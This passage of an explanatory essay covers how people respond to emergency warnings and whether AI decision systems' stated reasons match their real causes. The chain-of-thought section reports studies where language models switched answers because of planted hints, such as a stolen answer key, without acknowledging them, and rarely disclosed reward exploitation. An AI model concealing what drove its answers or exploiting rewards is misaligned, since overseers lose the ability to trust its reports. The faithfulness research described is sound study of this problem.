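*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) draws on decades of disaster research to describe how people decide what to do in an emergency, which hardly ever involves computing p × L. In the model, a decision starts from three kinds of evidence: things in the environment, such as a funnel cloud; other people's behaviour, such as neighbours loading a car; and warnings. People must receive this information, pay attention to it and understand it before they form views about the threat, the actions open to them, and the authorities and others involved, including how expert and trustworthy they are. These views lead to a decision, but circumstances can help or hinder people in carrying it out, as when someone decides to leave but has no car.

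A warning can fail at any of these stages. In Saragosa, Texas, tornado warnings on English-language radio did not reach residents who listened to Spanish-language stations. People may not be able to recognize the danger themselves, either. A tornado is easy to see and hear, but people often misread the retreat of the sea before a tsunami, and they cannot sense radiation at all. Lindell and Perry note that even a resident who gets the message, understands it and knows which areas are at risk may not be able to tell whether she is in one.

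People who are unsure at one stage tend to look for more information before moving to the next, so each stage the sender neglects adds to the delay. Lindell and Perry warn that an ambiguous message can start a cycle of searching and thinking that lasts until it is too late to act. They allow, however, that an extremely credible or powerful source might get immediate compliance without giving any reason for evacuating or mentioning any alternative.

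They also argue that crowds rarely panic, contrary to common belief. When people respond badly to a disaster, it is more often because they had inadequate information than because they reasoned poorly. This matters for the dam because officials who expect panic have a reason to keep a message vague.

The model is a useful checklist for anyone who writes warnings. It is less useful for predicting what a particular person will do because, as Lindell and Perry acknowledge, few people go through every step in order. Allowing for skipped steps also makes the model hard to disprove. The evidence on cost is weaker than the cost-loss rule would suggest. In studies of long-term precautions, people were generally less likely to adopt those that took more money or effort, but the effects were small and not statistically significant. However, most of those precautions were cheap compared with leaving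 a city.

Knowing that a hazard is coming does not always lead people to act early. RTI's *Hurricane Helene Flood Communication Research* found that most participants in western North Carolina knew about the 2024 storm beforehand but made their decisions reactively, as its effects grew worse. The sample was small and included few of the people who suffered most. Still, the finding is plausible, because people who know that a storm is coming, but not what it will do to their own road, have little reason to leave early.

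### Milling

Disaster researchers use the term "milling" for what people do when they look for confirmation of a warning before responding to it. According to PreventionWeb, the sociologists Turner and Killian used the word for the way people mill about in a crowd while a shared idea of what to do emerges, and Dennis Mileti later applied it to the way people seek and share information after a warning. *Don't panic*, from the UGA College of Public Health, reports that when Hawaii sent out a false alert of an incoming missile in 2018, most respondents to a later survey had looked for more information about the attack instead of taking shelter immediately. Sarah DeYoung, who worked on the survey, described milling as "getting a sense of what other people are doing".

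The cost-loss rule recommends milling for the badly informed resident below the dam, though officials tend to see it as a dangerous waste of time, and for some people it is. If L is 200 and she leaves at once, her expected loss is 1. If she can first find out whether her street will flood, she has only a 1% chance of needing to leave, so her expected loss falls to 0.01. The delay might trap her, but even a 25% chance of being trapped if the flood is coming would add only about 0.5, so checking would still be the better choice.

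With L at 2,000, checking is worthwhile only if the delay has less than about a 10% chance of trapping her. This calculation is an average over the city. The same delay could be fatal for a family on the riverbank, but they can't tell from the message that they are the exception. So making the order sound more urgent won't stop milling unless it also persuades people that L is large. Telling people whether they are in the flood zone removes most of their reason to mill.

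Even people with emergency management experience may not take shelter immediately. In a focus group of emergency management professionals who read short test alerts about radiation, one participant said, "even as an emergency manager, I don't think I would take shelter first". The focus group was part of the largest set of experiments on what a phone alert should contain.

### Ninety characters or 1,380

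*Communication of emergency public warnings* (Mileti and Sorenson, 1990) drew on more than 200 studies and found that a warning's source, consistency, credibility and accuracy all influence how people respond, as do the recipients' age, gender and experience. But those studies predated mobile phone alerts and could offer no guidance on writing a message to fit a small screen. When the United States introduced these alerts, each could contain only 90 characters, about the length of a short sentence.

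Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, compared alerts of that length with alerts of 140 and 1,380 characters. They ran eight experiments between June and September 2013. Seven were online, with 2,012 people in total, mainly from California, and one was in a laboratory with 155 people. Most of the messages told people to take shelter from a radiological hazard. Participants rated how well they understood the message, how much they believed it, how likely they and others were to be injured or killed, and whether they would look for more information before acting.

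One experiment with 468 people tested the effect of leaving out part of a warning. Everyone read a message of up to 1,380 characters. Five of its six versions each left out one element: the source, the guidance (what to do and how), the hazard, the location or the time. The table gives the percentage of participants who scored above the midpoint on four of the measures. A high milling score is bad because it means that people expected to search before taking shelter.

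| Version | Understood what to do | Understood the risk | Felt personally at risk | Would mill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52% | 55% | 50% | 46% |
| No source | 64% | 70% | 62% | 40% |
| No guidance | 17% | 60% | 54% | 66% |
| No hazard | 47% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| No location | 59% | 53% | 44% | 50% |
| No time | 58% | 68% | 54% | 40% |

Bean and colleagues conclude that guidance and the description of the hazard matter most. The study's design partly guarantees this result, since people who had received no instructions could hardly say they knew what to do. The rise in milling from 46% to 66% is more informative, because it suggests that missing guidance also makes people slower to act. Removing the description of the hazard made people feel less at risk, which fits the idea that they cannot judge L without it.

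Surprisingly, people scored better on all four measures when the message didn't name its sender. This is probably noise, since each version had fewer than 80 readers on average and a gap of ten points could easily arise by chance. People in an online experiment also have no reason to suspect a hoax, and a missing source probably does harm mainly by making people suspect one.

The small effect of leaving out the location is more surprising, because location was decisive in the dam calculation. The experiment probably found so little harm because it measured whether a message would make people act, without checking whether those people were in danger. Every participant was supposed to imagine that the hazard threatened them and that they should take shelter. None represented the 495,000 residents whose best choice was to ignore the alarm. A message without a location could therefore score well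 on these measures and still lead people to evacuate the wrong part of a city.

Another of the experiments, which tested maps with 90-character alerts on 202 participants, gives better evidence of the value of location. When a map marked both the danger area and the reader's own position, 64% scored above the midpoint for feeling personally at risk, compared with 48% of those who saw no map. A map that showed the danger area without the reader's position did slightly worse than no map, at 43%. Readers apparently needed to know where they were in relation to the hazard.

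The direct comparison of message lengths involved only the 155 people in the laboratory. Bean and colleagues conclude that the 1,380-character message was best at helping people understand the warning and see it as relevant to themselves, and that it made them less inclined to mill, that is, to search for confirmation. In three further online experiments, with 247 to 267 people each, they varied the hazard, using radiation, a gunman and a tsunami. The long messages had much the same effect for all three hazards, but the effect of the short ones varied, apparently because people relied on what they already believed about each danger. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) also found that longer messages made people less inclined to mill, but the same six researchers wrote both publications, so the two are not independent evidence.

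Length is also a crude way to describe the difference. A message of 1,380 characters has room for more facts, and nobody would expect padding to help. The limit for American phone alerts has since risen to 360 characters, a length that none of these experiments tested. Writers can use the results to choose which facts to include, but not to prove that 360 characters are enough.

The experiments recorded opinions and intentions, so Bean and colleagues also surveyed people who had been through a real flood. Severe flooding hit Boulder, Colorado, in September 2013, and the following year the researchers interviewed 496 residents who had received an alert by phone. Residents who recalled more about what to do, where it would flood and by when to act also reported understanding the warnings better. The association is modest, and people who understood a warning well may remember more of it. More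 than a quarter of the recipients had not thought the alert was meant for them. Its phrase "in this area" had to cover everyone whose phone received it.

A study of four communities in Ethiopia and South Africa supports the same conclusion but has the same weakness. According to PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk communication library*, people who received a warning directly reported that it was more complete, and were more likely to take protective action, than people who heard it second-hand. The more complete warning may have led them to act, but so may whatever put them in direct contact with the authorities. Research on some hazards is also limited. Sutton (2018) found little to guide people writing tsunami warnings.

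### The San Juan River

The county's flood alert for New Mexico's San Juan River has 91 characters, close to the old limit. A machine rewrote it for Grist in about 240 characters, including the blanks. Comparing the two versions shows what the extra length achieved.

| | County's alert | Machine's version |
|---|---|---|
| Source | None | San Juan County |
| Hazard | Breached banks, rising water | Rising floodwater |
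| Location | None | A blank |
| Who should leave | Not stated | A blank |
| When | Now | Now |
| What to do | Evacuate; a named park is open | Leave for higher ground; keep out of floodwater; the same park is open |
| Further information | None | A blank |

The rewrite is clearly better on source and guidance. It would reassure people who doubted the message, and its warning about floodwater addresses q, the risk of being caught on the way out. But the machine left the location blank because the original didn't contain it. Until someone fills it in, residents can't estimate p any better than before. The blank at least shows the official that something is missing, which a fluent sentence about "the affected area" would not have done.

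The machine also removed some information. The county had said that the river had broken its banks, but the new version mentions only rising floodwater, which sounds less serious. Neither version gives the water's depth or speed. The new version also leaves out that the park was open to RVs, which would matter to anyone who lived in one. Somebody checking the draft for clarity could easily miss both losses because it reads so much better than the original.

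During the Boulder flood, sirens along the creek broadcast an instruction to "proceed to higher ground". When Bean and colleagues asked people who had heard it how many feet above the creek they thought that meant, the answers varied widely. A shortened test message was also ambiguous. It began with the police department's name followed by "Shelter now", and some readers in a focus group thought the police were running a shelter that they should go and find.

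### Two alerts in Austin

The Austin evacuation alert was the second confusing message in that city within a few days. KEDT reports that earlier in May 2026, police had told nearly 52,000 South Austin residents to shelter in place because a "dangerous violent person with warrants" was nearby. That alert didn't mention Austin or identify the neighbourhoods at risk.

If the man posed a threat to one household, and each recipient lived in a separate one, each recipient's p would be about 1 in 52,000 without a location. For someone already at home for the night, C was close to zero, so staying indoors still made sense. For someone about to collect a child from school, C was the harm of leaving the child there, and L would have to be 52,000 times as large to justify staying indoors. If the alert had named a neighbourhood of 500 households, p would have been about a hundred times higher for the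 people there, and everyone else could have gone out.

The evacuation alert a few days later went to only 1,300 people, so the location was more specific. But evacuating has a high C, and the message named no hazard, so residents couldn't use it to estimate L. As Lindell and Perry would have predicted, they looked for more information. One resident who was about to finish work asked in a neighbourhood chat, "Does this mean I can't come home?" Residents can't answer that question from an evacuation order unless it includes a reason or a boundary.

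Both alerts linked to a longer message, a sensible way around the length limit. Bean and colleagues had recommended links because Boulder residents who received one reported starting to avoid flooded areas sooner than those who didn't. In Austin, however, some people took the link for spam or phishing. This may be partly because the alert didn't name the agency that sent it. People have learned not to click links from unnamed senders, so leaving out the agency's name also kept them from seeing the details.

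After consulting the city's emergency office, Austin's police sent a better citywide alert about a shooting spree on 17 May, with areas to avoid and instructions for getting updates. Martin Ritchey, who runs emergency communications for the regional council, thought it struck the right balance. The department also promised to identify itself consistently and write more templates.

### When more information doesn't help

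Extra facts may not always improve a warning. Recent survey evidence suggests that people care more about who informs them, and through which channel, than about how much they learn. *Identifying Information Voids During Weather-related Disasters* (Vijaykumar, Craig and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 897 people in Belgium, Germany, Poland and Florida after floods and storms in 2024. The researchers looked for "information voids", meaning gaps between what people wanted and what they got, in the quantity, quality, sources and channels of information.

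The ranking comes from their earlier report on the 590 Europeans in the sample, *Detecting Information Voids During Floods in the Central European Region* (Vijaykumar, Craig and colleagues, 2024). The gaps were largest for channels, then sources, and were smaller and about equal for quantity and quality. In Poland, for example, people wanted to receive information by email, radio and text message far more than they were able to.

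This is a good reason to send warnings through several channels, but it is weak evidence that content matters less. The surveys measured dissatisfaction and did not test whether filling a gap would change what people did. The sizes of the gaps are also hard to compare. For quantity, participants rated how much information they had received on a scale from 1 to 21, and the researchers treated 11 as ideal. For channels, the researchers compared how often participants preferred to use each one with how often they had used it. They then rescaled each measure to run from 0 at its lowest value to 10 at its highest, so a 6 for channels and a 6 for quantity need not be gaps of the same size. The respondents were fluent in English and answered online, so they are an unusual sample of Polish or Belgian flood victims.

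The full study found significant gaps on all four dimensions in both Belgium and Florida, so people did notice shortages of information. In the European results on quantity and quality, the largest gaps concerned where and when the flood would come, two of the facts a resident needs to work out p and q.

Wildfire messages provide better evidence that detail can be counterproductive. Alfonso Pedraza-Martinez and colleagues analysed the response to Cal Fire's messages about 27 California fires in 2017. The University of Notre Dame reported in January 2025 that updates on the numbers of firefighters and engines sent to a fire made social media users more afraid and less inclined to heed official warnings. Describing the crew's experience reduced fear and made people more willing to comply. The researchers think readers took a large deployment as a sign that the fire was growing.

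If readers took it that way, the cost-loss rule would predict more compliance, because a growing fire raises both p and L. Fear may have interfered with the calculation. However, Bean and colleagues found no relationship in Boulder between how frightened people were and how long they waited before avoiding flooded areas. The two studies differ in hazard and method, and neither observed people deciding in the moment, so the effect of fear remains unsettled. Either way, the number of fire engines is not much use to a resident, because she has to guess the danger from it when the sender could have described the danger directly.

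Useful facts can also confuse people when they come in the wrong order. The 1,380-character message confused many people in the focus groups when it put the instructions before the hazard. One complained, "I have no idea why until the end of the message." The same order had seemed slightly better than the usual one in a 90-character alert, presumably because readers reached the hazard within a second or two. For the long message, readers preferred the source first, then the hazard, then what to do.

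A duty officer typing under pressure has to choose between writing a complete alert and sending one quickly. Ritchey told KEDT that delaying an alert, or not sending one, can be even worse than sending a bad one. The automated dam system can send a complete alert without delay if engineers have mapped the likely flood beforehand, because software can send an order with the names of the streets at risk as quickly as one without them.

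## What an explanation is, and whether the stated reason is the real one

Engineers at the dam could add a reason to the order, so that it reads "Leave now by the north road. The south bridge will flood." A resident can then see why she shouldn't drive south, and the duty officer can send somebody to look at the bridge. But neither of them can tell from the message whether the bridge affected the system's choice. The software may send people north every time, while a separate program supplies a plausible reason.

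### Justifications, causes and descriptions

A justification gives reasons to think an action is right. For the dam order, the justification might be that the water will arrive within hours and only the north road will stay above it. A causal explanation identifies what made the system choose the action, such as a gauge reading that pushed the forecast past the level at which the software sends an order. A description of the model covers how the system works in general, including what kind of program it is, which data it learned from and how often it was right in tests. Developers often offer a description when someone asks for an explanation, but the same description would apply on a day without a flood, so it can't explain why the order came today.

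An order can be justified even if the stated reason is not why the system gave it. Suppose the message is right that the south bridge will flood, but the software never checks any bridge and chose the north road only because a programmer had set it as the default. Everyone who obeys the message gets out, and each sentence in it is true. It misleads only by implying that the system chose the route because of the bridge. This does no harm until a later flood covers the north road and leaves the south bridge dry. An official who believed the first message would expect the system to switch roads, but it would still send half a million people onto the flooded north road.

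A system can also state its real reason for a mistaken order. For example, a broken gauge may show high pressure in a sound dam, leading the system to order an unnecessary evacuation of the city and correctly cite the reading as its reason.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what caused the decision. It is separate from whether the reason is true, so an official has to check both whether the bridge will flood and whether the system's choice of road depended on the flood risk. Residents mostly need to know whether the bridge will flood, but operators and investigators also need to know whether that risk affected the choice, because they have to predict what the system will do next or find out what went wrong.

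A real cause can also fail to answer the question. "Why the north road?" might mean why north rather than south, or why drive north rather than go upstairs. A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" by giving only the causes that made the difference. Rain in the hills helped cause the order, but it doesn't explain the choice between two roads out of the same city.

### Reading the reasons off the program

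Some programs are structured so that software can extract faithful contrastive explanations from them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how to do this for programs built from beliefs, desires and intentions. These are all stored data. Beliefs are facts the program treats as true, desires are goals it is set to achieve, and intentions are plans it is carrying out.

Winikoff represents such a program as a goal-plan tree. Each goal branches into smaller goals or actions. At some goals the program must do everything on the branches, sometimes in a fixed order, and at others it picks one. Options can have conditions, and an action can have preconditions that must hold before the program can carry it out. A small tree for the dam might look like this:

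- Keep people safe (pick one)
  - Tell people to go upstairs
  - Evacuate, if there is time to leave (do both, in order)
    - Sound the sirens, if they have power
    - Choose a road (pick one)
      - Send people north, if the north road will stay dry
      - Send people south, if the south bridge will stay above water

Suppose the system sounds the sirens and sends people north. To answer "why did you send people north?", Winikoff's method collects six reasons of three kinds. The first kind is the goals above the action in the tree. The method leaves out "pick one" goals because the chosen option is more informative, so only the goal of evacuating remains. The second kind is the relevant beliefs. Three made the action possible: the sirens had power, there was time to leave, and the north road would stay dry. A fourth, that the south bridge would flood, ruled out an alternative. The third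 kind is preferences, which Winikoff calls "valuings". The system could have told people to go upstairs, so it must have ranked evacuation higher.

A resident who asks "why the north road rather than the south?" needs only two parts of the full answer. Winikoff treats her question as a filter on that answer. Both roads serve the goal of evacuating, so the filter removes that goal and the condition that there is time to leave. It removes the preference for evacuating over going upstairs because the system made that choice higher up the tree, before choosing between the roads. It also removes the sirens, on the assumption that someone who asks about the road accepts the earlier steps. The two remaining reasons are that the north road will stay dry and the south bridge will flood.

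In Winikoff's example, a program can get coffee from a staff kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. It picks up its own staff card to get into the kitchen. A full explanation of that step has six reasons, including that Ann, the colleague with the coffee machine, is out. If the question is why it took its own card rather than somebody else's, only two of those reasons remain: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it.

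If the person asking does not name an alternative, the method covers every action that could have replaced the chosen one and keeps any reason that would appear in at least one of the answers. The filter is also looser than it could be. If a third road branched from the same point, Winikoff's definition would apparently keep the reason for rejecting it, even when the question was only about the south road.

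Winikoff measured how much the filter shortens explanations by generating 1,000 random trees and comparing full and contrastive answers for every action and every suitable alternative. Once full explanations had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive answer stopped getting longer. This is encouraging for phone alerts, but random trees may not resemble a real emergency office's plans, and people had mixed reactions to the shorter answers.

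These explanations are faithful because the program acts on the same tree that supplies its reasons. But the tree records only the belief that the south bridge will flood, not where that belief came from. If a neural network supplied the belief, the explanation doesn't include how the network reached it. Preferences also appear without reasons unless the designers add those reasons. In Winikoff's study, software produced the reasons but a person put them into English by hand, which can introduce errors.

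### Scoring the inputs of a learned model

A neural network has no such tree. An engineer could print every number inside the dam's forecasting model and find none that stands for "too much water is seeping through".

Researchers therefore use feature attribution methods, which estimate, without changing the finished model, how much each input contributed to a particular output. One common method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. An invented forecasting model with two inputs shows how SHAP works and why another method can give a different answer.

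| Reservoir level | Seepage through the dam | Forecast chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 2% |
| High | Normal | 10% |
| Normal | High | 20% |
| High | High | 80% |

Today both readings are high, so the forecast is 80%, which is 78 points above its normal value. One way to divide those points between the inputs is to reset each one to normal separately. Resetting the level lowers the forecast to 20%, so the level gets 60 points. Resetting the seepage lowers it to 10%, so the seepage gets 70. These add up to 130 points, more than the 78 available, because the two inputs reinforce each other and this method counts their joint effect twice.

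SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect. The high level adds 8 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, for an average of 34. The seepage adds 18 or 70, for an average of 44. Now the scores add up to 78. Both methods' calculations are correct, but the methods measure different things.

The starting point matters even more. Both calculations compared today with a normal day. If seepage was already high last week but the level was normal, the forecast then was 20%, and the whole rise since is due to the level. A duty officer might send a crew to the drains after reading "mainly seepage", but open the spillway after reading "entirely the level". The starting point plays the same role as the alternative in a contrastive question, but the officer may not know which starting point the software used.

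Inputs that move together cause a further problem. Seepage usually rises with the water level, so the training data may have included very few days with a full reservoir and normal seepage. The model's 10% estimate for that combination could be little better than a guess, yet both methods rely on it. Attribution methods also handle such unlikely combinations differently, which is another reason their results can differ.

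Attribution is still useful because it could show an investigator that a forecast depended almost entirely on one broken gauge. But an attribution score doesn't show how the model used an input or whether it should have. Vemula, Gatti and Jehel make a similar complaint in *Breaking the Black Box* about models that predict how strongly the ground will shake in an earthquake. Existing machine-learned versions depend on after-the-fact explanations such as SHAP, and they think this opacity undermines confidence in high-stakes engineering decisions.

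### A language model's account of its own reasoning

Language models can give their reasons in plain English, but nothing guarantees that those reasons describe what produced the answer. Many models now write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. If an emergency office used one to read field reports and recommend a road, the duty officer could read its reasoning too. But that reasoning is also text the model generates, and something else might have produced the recommendation.

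In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the main evidence back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They planted biases in the questions they gave models, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the answers in a pattern. These changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned the biases.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested newer systems trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of these cases, and in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length does not indicate honesty. The researchers also found that when a model was rewarded in training for exploiting hints, it disclosed doing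 so in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. A hint counted as an influence only if the model switched to the hinted answer. The five hints that consisted of added text produced 10,276 such switches. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. A separate procedure searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

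| What the hint claimed | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the separate procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
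| A stolen answer key gave this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The best model acknowledged the hint 89.9% of the time and the worst 39.7%, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Larger models were not reliably better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, changes to the model or a broader standard for acknowledgment might explain the gap.

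Quoting a single rate could mislead, because the two columns of percentages can differ widely. For the professor's opinion, the gap is 43 points, probably because the word search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the opinion. A model can mention an expert and then give an argument that supposedly reaches the same answer independently.

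The lowest rate in the table may also be too low. The sixth hint added no text and only moved the target answer to the top of the list. Models still switched answers in 186 of its trials, about 3%. If models switch by chance that often, up to 29% of the 650 switches in the top row could have had nothing to do with the hint, and a faithful explanation of those switches would not have mentioned it.

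Even so, the ranking is worrying for an emergency office, because models were least likely to acknowledge hints involving an expert or their own earlier answer. A field report that includes the mayor's preferred road or yesterday's order could similarly influence a model's answer without being acknowledged. Multiple-choice questions are very different from evacuation planning, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to run the test there.

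It also matters whether the officer sees the model's reasoning or only its final answer. Using a cruder count of keywords, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning passages but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. His companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the answer, only the reasoning mentioned the hint, and in 11.8% neither the reasoning nor the answer did. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a short final answer has to leave most things out. An office that displays only the recommendation and a brief summary would discard much of the evidence of what influenced the recommendation.

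Showing the full reasoning would help but would not be enough. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites research called "Reasoning Theater", which examined activity inside models and found that some had settled on an answer early but kept generating reasoning. Asking for more reasoning may not improve the decision either. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models treated sources, with written reasoning switched on and off. The models responded to whether a source sounded methodical but barely distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones. This weakness was present before the reasoning began, and the reasoning didn't correct it.

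The model could also check its own work in a fresh session. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tried this on answers that contained illogical shortcuts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 questions on which people had confirmed an error, and the paper takes such results as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their mistakes. But it also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions. An officer using that checker would see warnings most of the time, whether or not the recommendations were sound.

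Baker and colleagues are more optimistic. According to Young, they argue that written reasoning can be very useful for catching dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't match the model's computation exactly. That seems right. A reader learns something important when a model's reasoning mentions a stolen answer key, but much less when it mentions nothing suspicious. These experiments cover models from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better or worse.

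### Testing whether the bridge mattered

An official who can run the system again can test its stated reason. Suppose the system sends people north and the stated reason is that the south bridge is unsafe. She can mark the bridge as safe, keep everything else the same and look at the new order. If it sends people south, the original choice depended on the bridge. If it still sends them north, the bridge made no difference to that order.

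The system may still take the bridge into account. Perhaps a landslide has also blocked the south road, and either problem would have been enough to rule that road out. The table shows what three different designs would do, with the real situation in the top row.

| South bridge | South road | Design that checks both | Design that checks only for landslides | Design that always chooses north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
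| Will flood | Blocked | North | North | North |
| Safe | Blocked | North | North | North |
| Will flood | Clear | North | South | North |
| Safe | Clear | South | South | North |

Marking the bridge safe doesn't change where any of the designs sends people, so that test alone can't distinguish them. The official has to remove the landslide as well. The design that checks both problems then sends people north when the bridge will flood and south when it is safe, so the bridge does influence it. The bridge never makes a difference to the other two designs, so for them the stated reason is unfaithful. Even for the design that checks both, a complete message would have mentioned the landslide.

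Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have over a million. But twenty conditions have only 190 pairs, so changing them two at a time is manageable. This would find a cause hidden by one backup, like the landslide, but not one hidden by two.

Some inputs also carry the same information. If the official marks the bridge safe but leaves the river gauge at a record high, a learned model may still treat the bridge as flooded and give the same order, even though the danger to the bridge was the real reason for it. She needs to change the river level too, or she will be testing a situation that could never occur.

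Tests on language models need to be repeated because the same input can produce different answers. If the model recommends the south road in two of ten runs whether or not the bridge is safe, a single switch to that road doesn't show that the bridge affected the recommendation. The hint experiments use the same logic in reverse. Researchers add a cause, check that the answer changes, and then look for the cause in the explanation. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young also describes, altered the written reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. The answer depended on that reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

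### Whether built-in physics makes a difference

A description of a model can be unfaithful too. Developers of earthquake software often say that their neural networks incorporate the laws of seismology, which sounds like a good reason to trust the forecasts. According to the Russian newspaper Novaya Gazeta Yug, Boris Kriuk of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published a way to check this claim in the journal *Sustainability* in 2026. He found that if developers build a law in badly, it can be present only formally, and the network learns as if it weren't there.

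To see how that could happen, it helps to know how a law gets into a network. One common way is to add a penalty during training:

total error = forecast error + λ × penalty for breaking the law

The number λ sets how much weight the law gets. *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* (2026) gives an example in which a model estimates when an earthquake's waves reached each measuring station. The laws of physics give the expected arrival times based on the earthquake's position, and the penalty grows with the gaps between the estimated and expected times.

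Training adjusts the network's numbers a little at a time to reduce the total error. A penalty can therefore affect one of those numbers only if changing the number changes the penalty. Take the Gutenberg–Richter law, which describes how much rarer large earthquakes are than small ones:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M, and b is usually close to 1, which means that each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. A developer might add b to the model and have training fit it to the earthquake records, but never connect it to the part that makes the forecasts. The value of b would look sensible and the penalty would shrink, yet every forecast would be the same as without the law. The bridge test would reveal this. Train the model again with λ set to zero, keep everything else the same and compare the forecasts. Where two laws overlap,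 remove them together. (The newspaper describes Kriuk's own check only as a simple one that covers each law separately.)

Kriuk also found it unconvincing when developers point out that their model has learned values that match the textbook. The same model learned different values depending on how he prepared the data, and all of them looked plausible. The differences were many times larger than those between repeated training runs. A match would prove nothing if the developers had limited the values to a plausible range in advance.

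Kriuk had used much the same argument himself a few months earlier, when he and Fedor Kriuk released an earthquake model called POSEIDON in January 2026. *POSEIDON* (2026) describes earlier systems as using seismic laws only to check results, not to train the models. According to EIN Presswire's *Researchers Release POSEIDON, the Largest Physics‑Informed Earthquake Prediction System* (2026), the model's b settled at 0.752, which the team took as support for its physical validity. It is not clear that POSEIDON is the model Kriuk later checked. He had also helped to create the model he checked, but that model was trained on strong earthquakes over about 15 years, while POSEIDON's data cover more than 30 years and include very small earthquakes.

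Novaya Gazeta Yug reports that Kriuk trained the model on earlier earthquakes and tested it on later ones, then asked which decisions it could improve, given the cost of precautions and the possible losses. The model was useful for judging whether a new tremor belonged to a continuing series, which helps officials decide how long to keep inspectors in an area or a cordon around a damaged building. For tsunamis, it did no better than simple statistics from past years, so Kriuk concluded that nobody should use it to decide on evacuations.

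A model can have this weakness despite a good overall score. POSEIDON's press release gave a score of 0.971 for tsunami detection, meaning that the model would rank a random earthquake that caused a tsunami above a random one that didn't 97.1% of the time. Most of the alarms from a model with that score could still be false because, as with the dam's flood detector, the events are rare. Only 1.14% of the earthquakes in the data caused tsunamis.

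Kriuk also published a list of places where drafts of his paper didn't match the software, and some of these mismatches changed his conclusions. Even a developer's description of his own model can therefore be wrong. The newspaper gives no figures for the size of these effects, so its report is better evidence that such checks are needed than of how often physical laws turn out to be idle.

### Should the model be readable from the start?

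Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid most of these tests by using models people can read. In a 2019 article she argued that after-the-fact explanations are the wrong tool for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which. Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate. She argued that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements in a table, and that building them tends to expose faults in the data.

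Others make a similar case for hazards. Vemula and colleagues built a model of earthquake shaking that is meant to be interpretable without SHAP. A European Geosciences Union article features work by Degen and colleagues (2025) on machine learning for decisions such as where to store waste that must stay isolated for a million years. The article argues that "trust me" is not an acceptable answer when a mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible.

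The main objection to insisting on an explanation is that readable models may miss disasters that opaque ones would catch. If so, insisting on one could lead to deaths, and most people living below a dam would presumably prefer a warning without an explanation to no warning.

The evidence from hazard forecasting depends on the task. In 2018 a team including researchers from Harvard and Google trained a neural network with more than 13,000 adjustable numbers to predict where aftershocks would strike. The following year Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched its accuracy with a formula that had two. Kriuk's comparison was similar, since his network was only slightly better than long-established algorithms that train in seconds on an ordinary computer. (An old algorithm isn't necessarily a readable one, so this is better evidence against complexity than for interpretability.)

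Flood forecasting provides evidence for the other side. In 2024 Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could predict extreme floods on rivers without gauges five days ahead. Its five-day forecasts were about as reliable as the same-day estimates of a leading global system that uses explicit equations for how water moves. A city benefits far more from five days' notice than from a readable formula. Smoke detection is another hard case for Rudin, because nobody has a short rule that separates smoke from fog in a camera image.

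Both sides could accept a comparison that also counts the misses officials catch. Suppose an opaque model misses 1 flood in 100 and a readable one misses 3, but officials who understand the readable model notice some of its misses in time. The readable model is safer only if officials read it and act on more than two-thirds of the floods it misses. If they can also catch some of the opaque model's misses, for example by watching the river, they have to catch an even larger share of the readable model's.

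The dam system could use both kinds of model. A neural network could forecast the water, because a learned model may well be more accurate there, and a readable decision tree could choose the road, since there are only a few options and the conditions are easy to state. "North rather than south, because the south bridge will flood" would then be a faithful account of how the system chose the road. The forecast would remain opaque, but it is about a particular bridge, so the duty officer can compare it with the river.

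## What explanations do to people's behaviour

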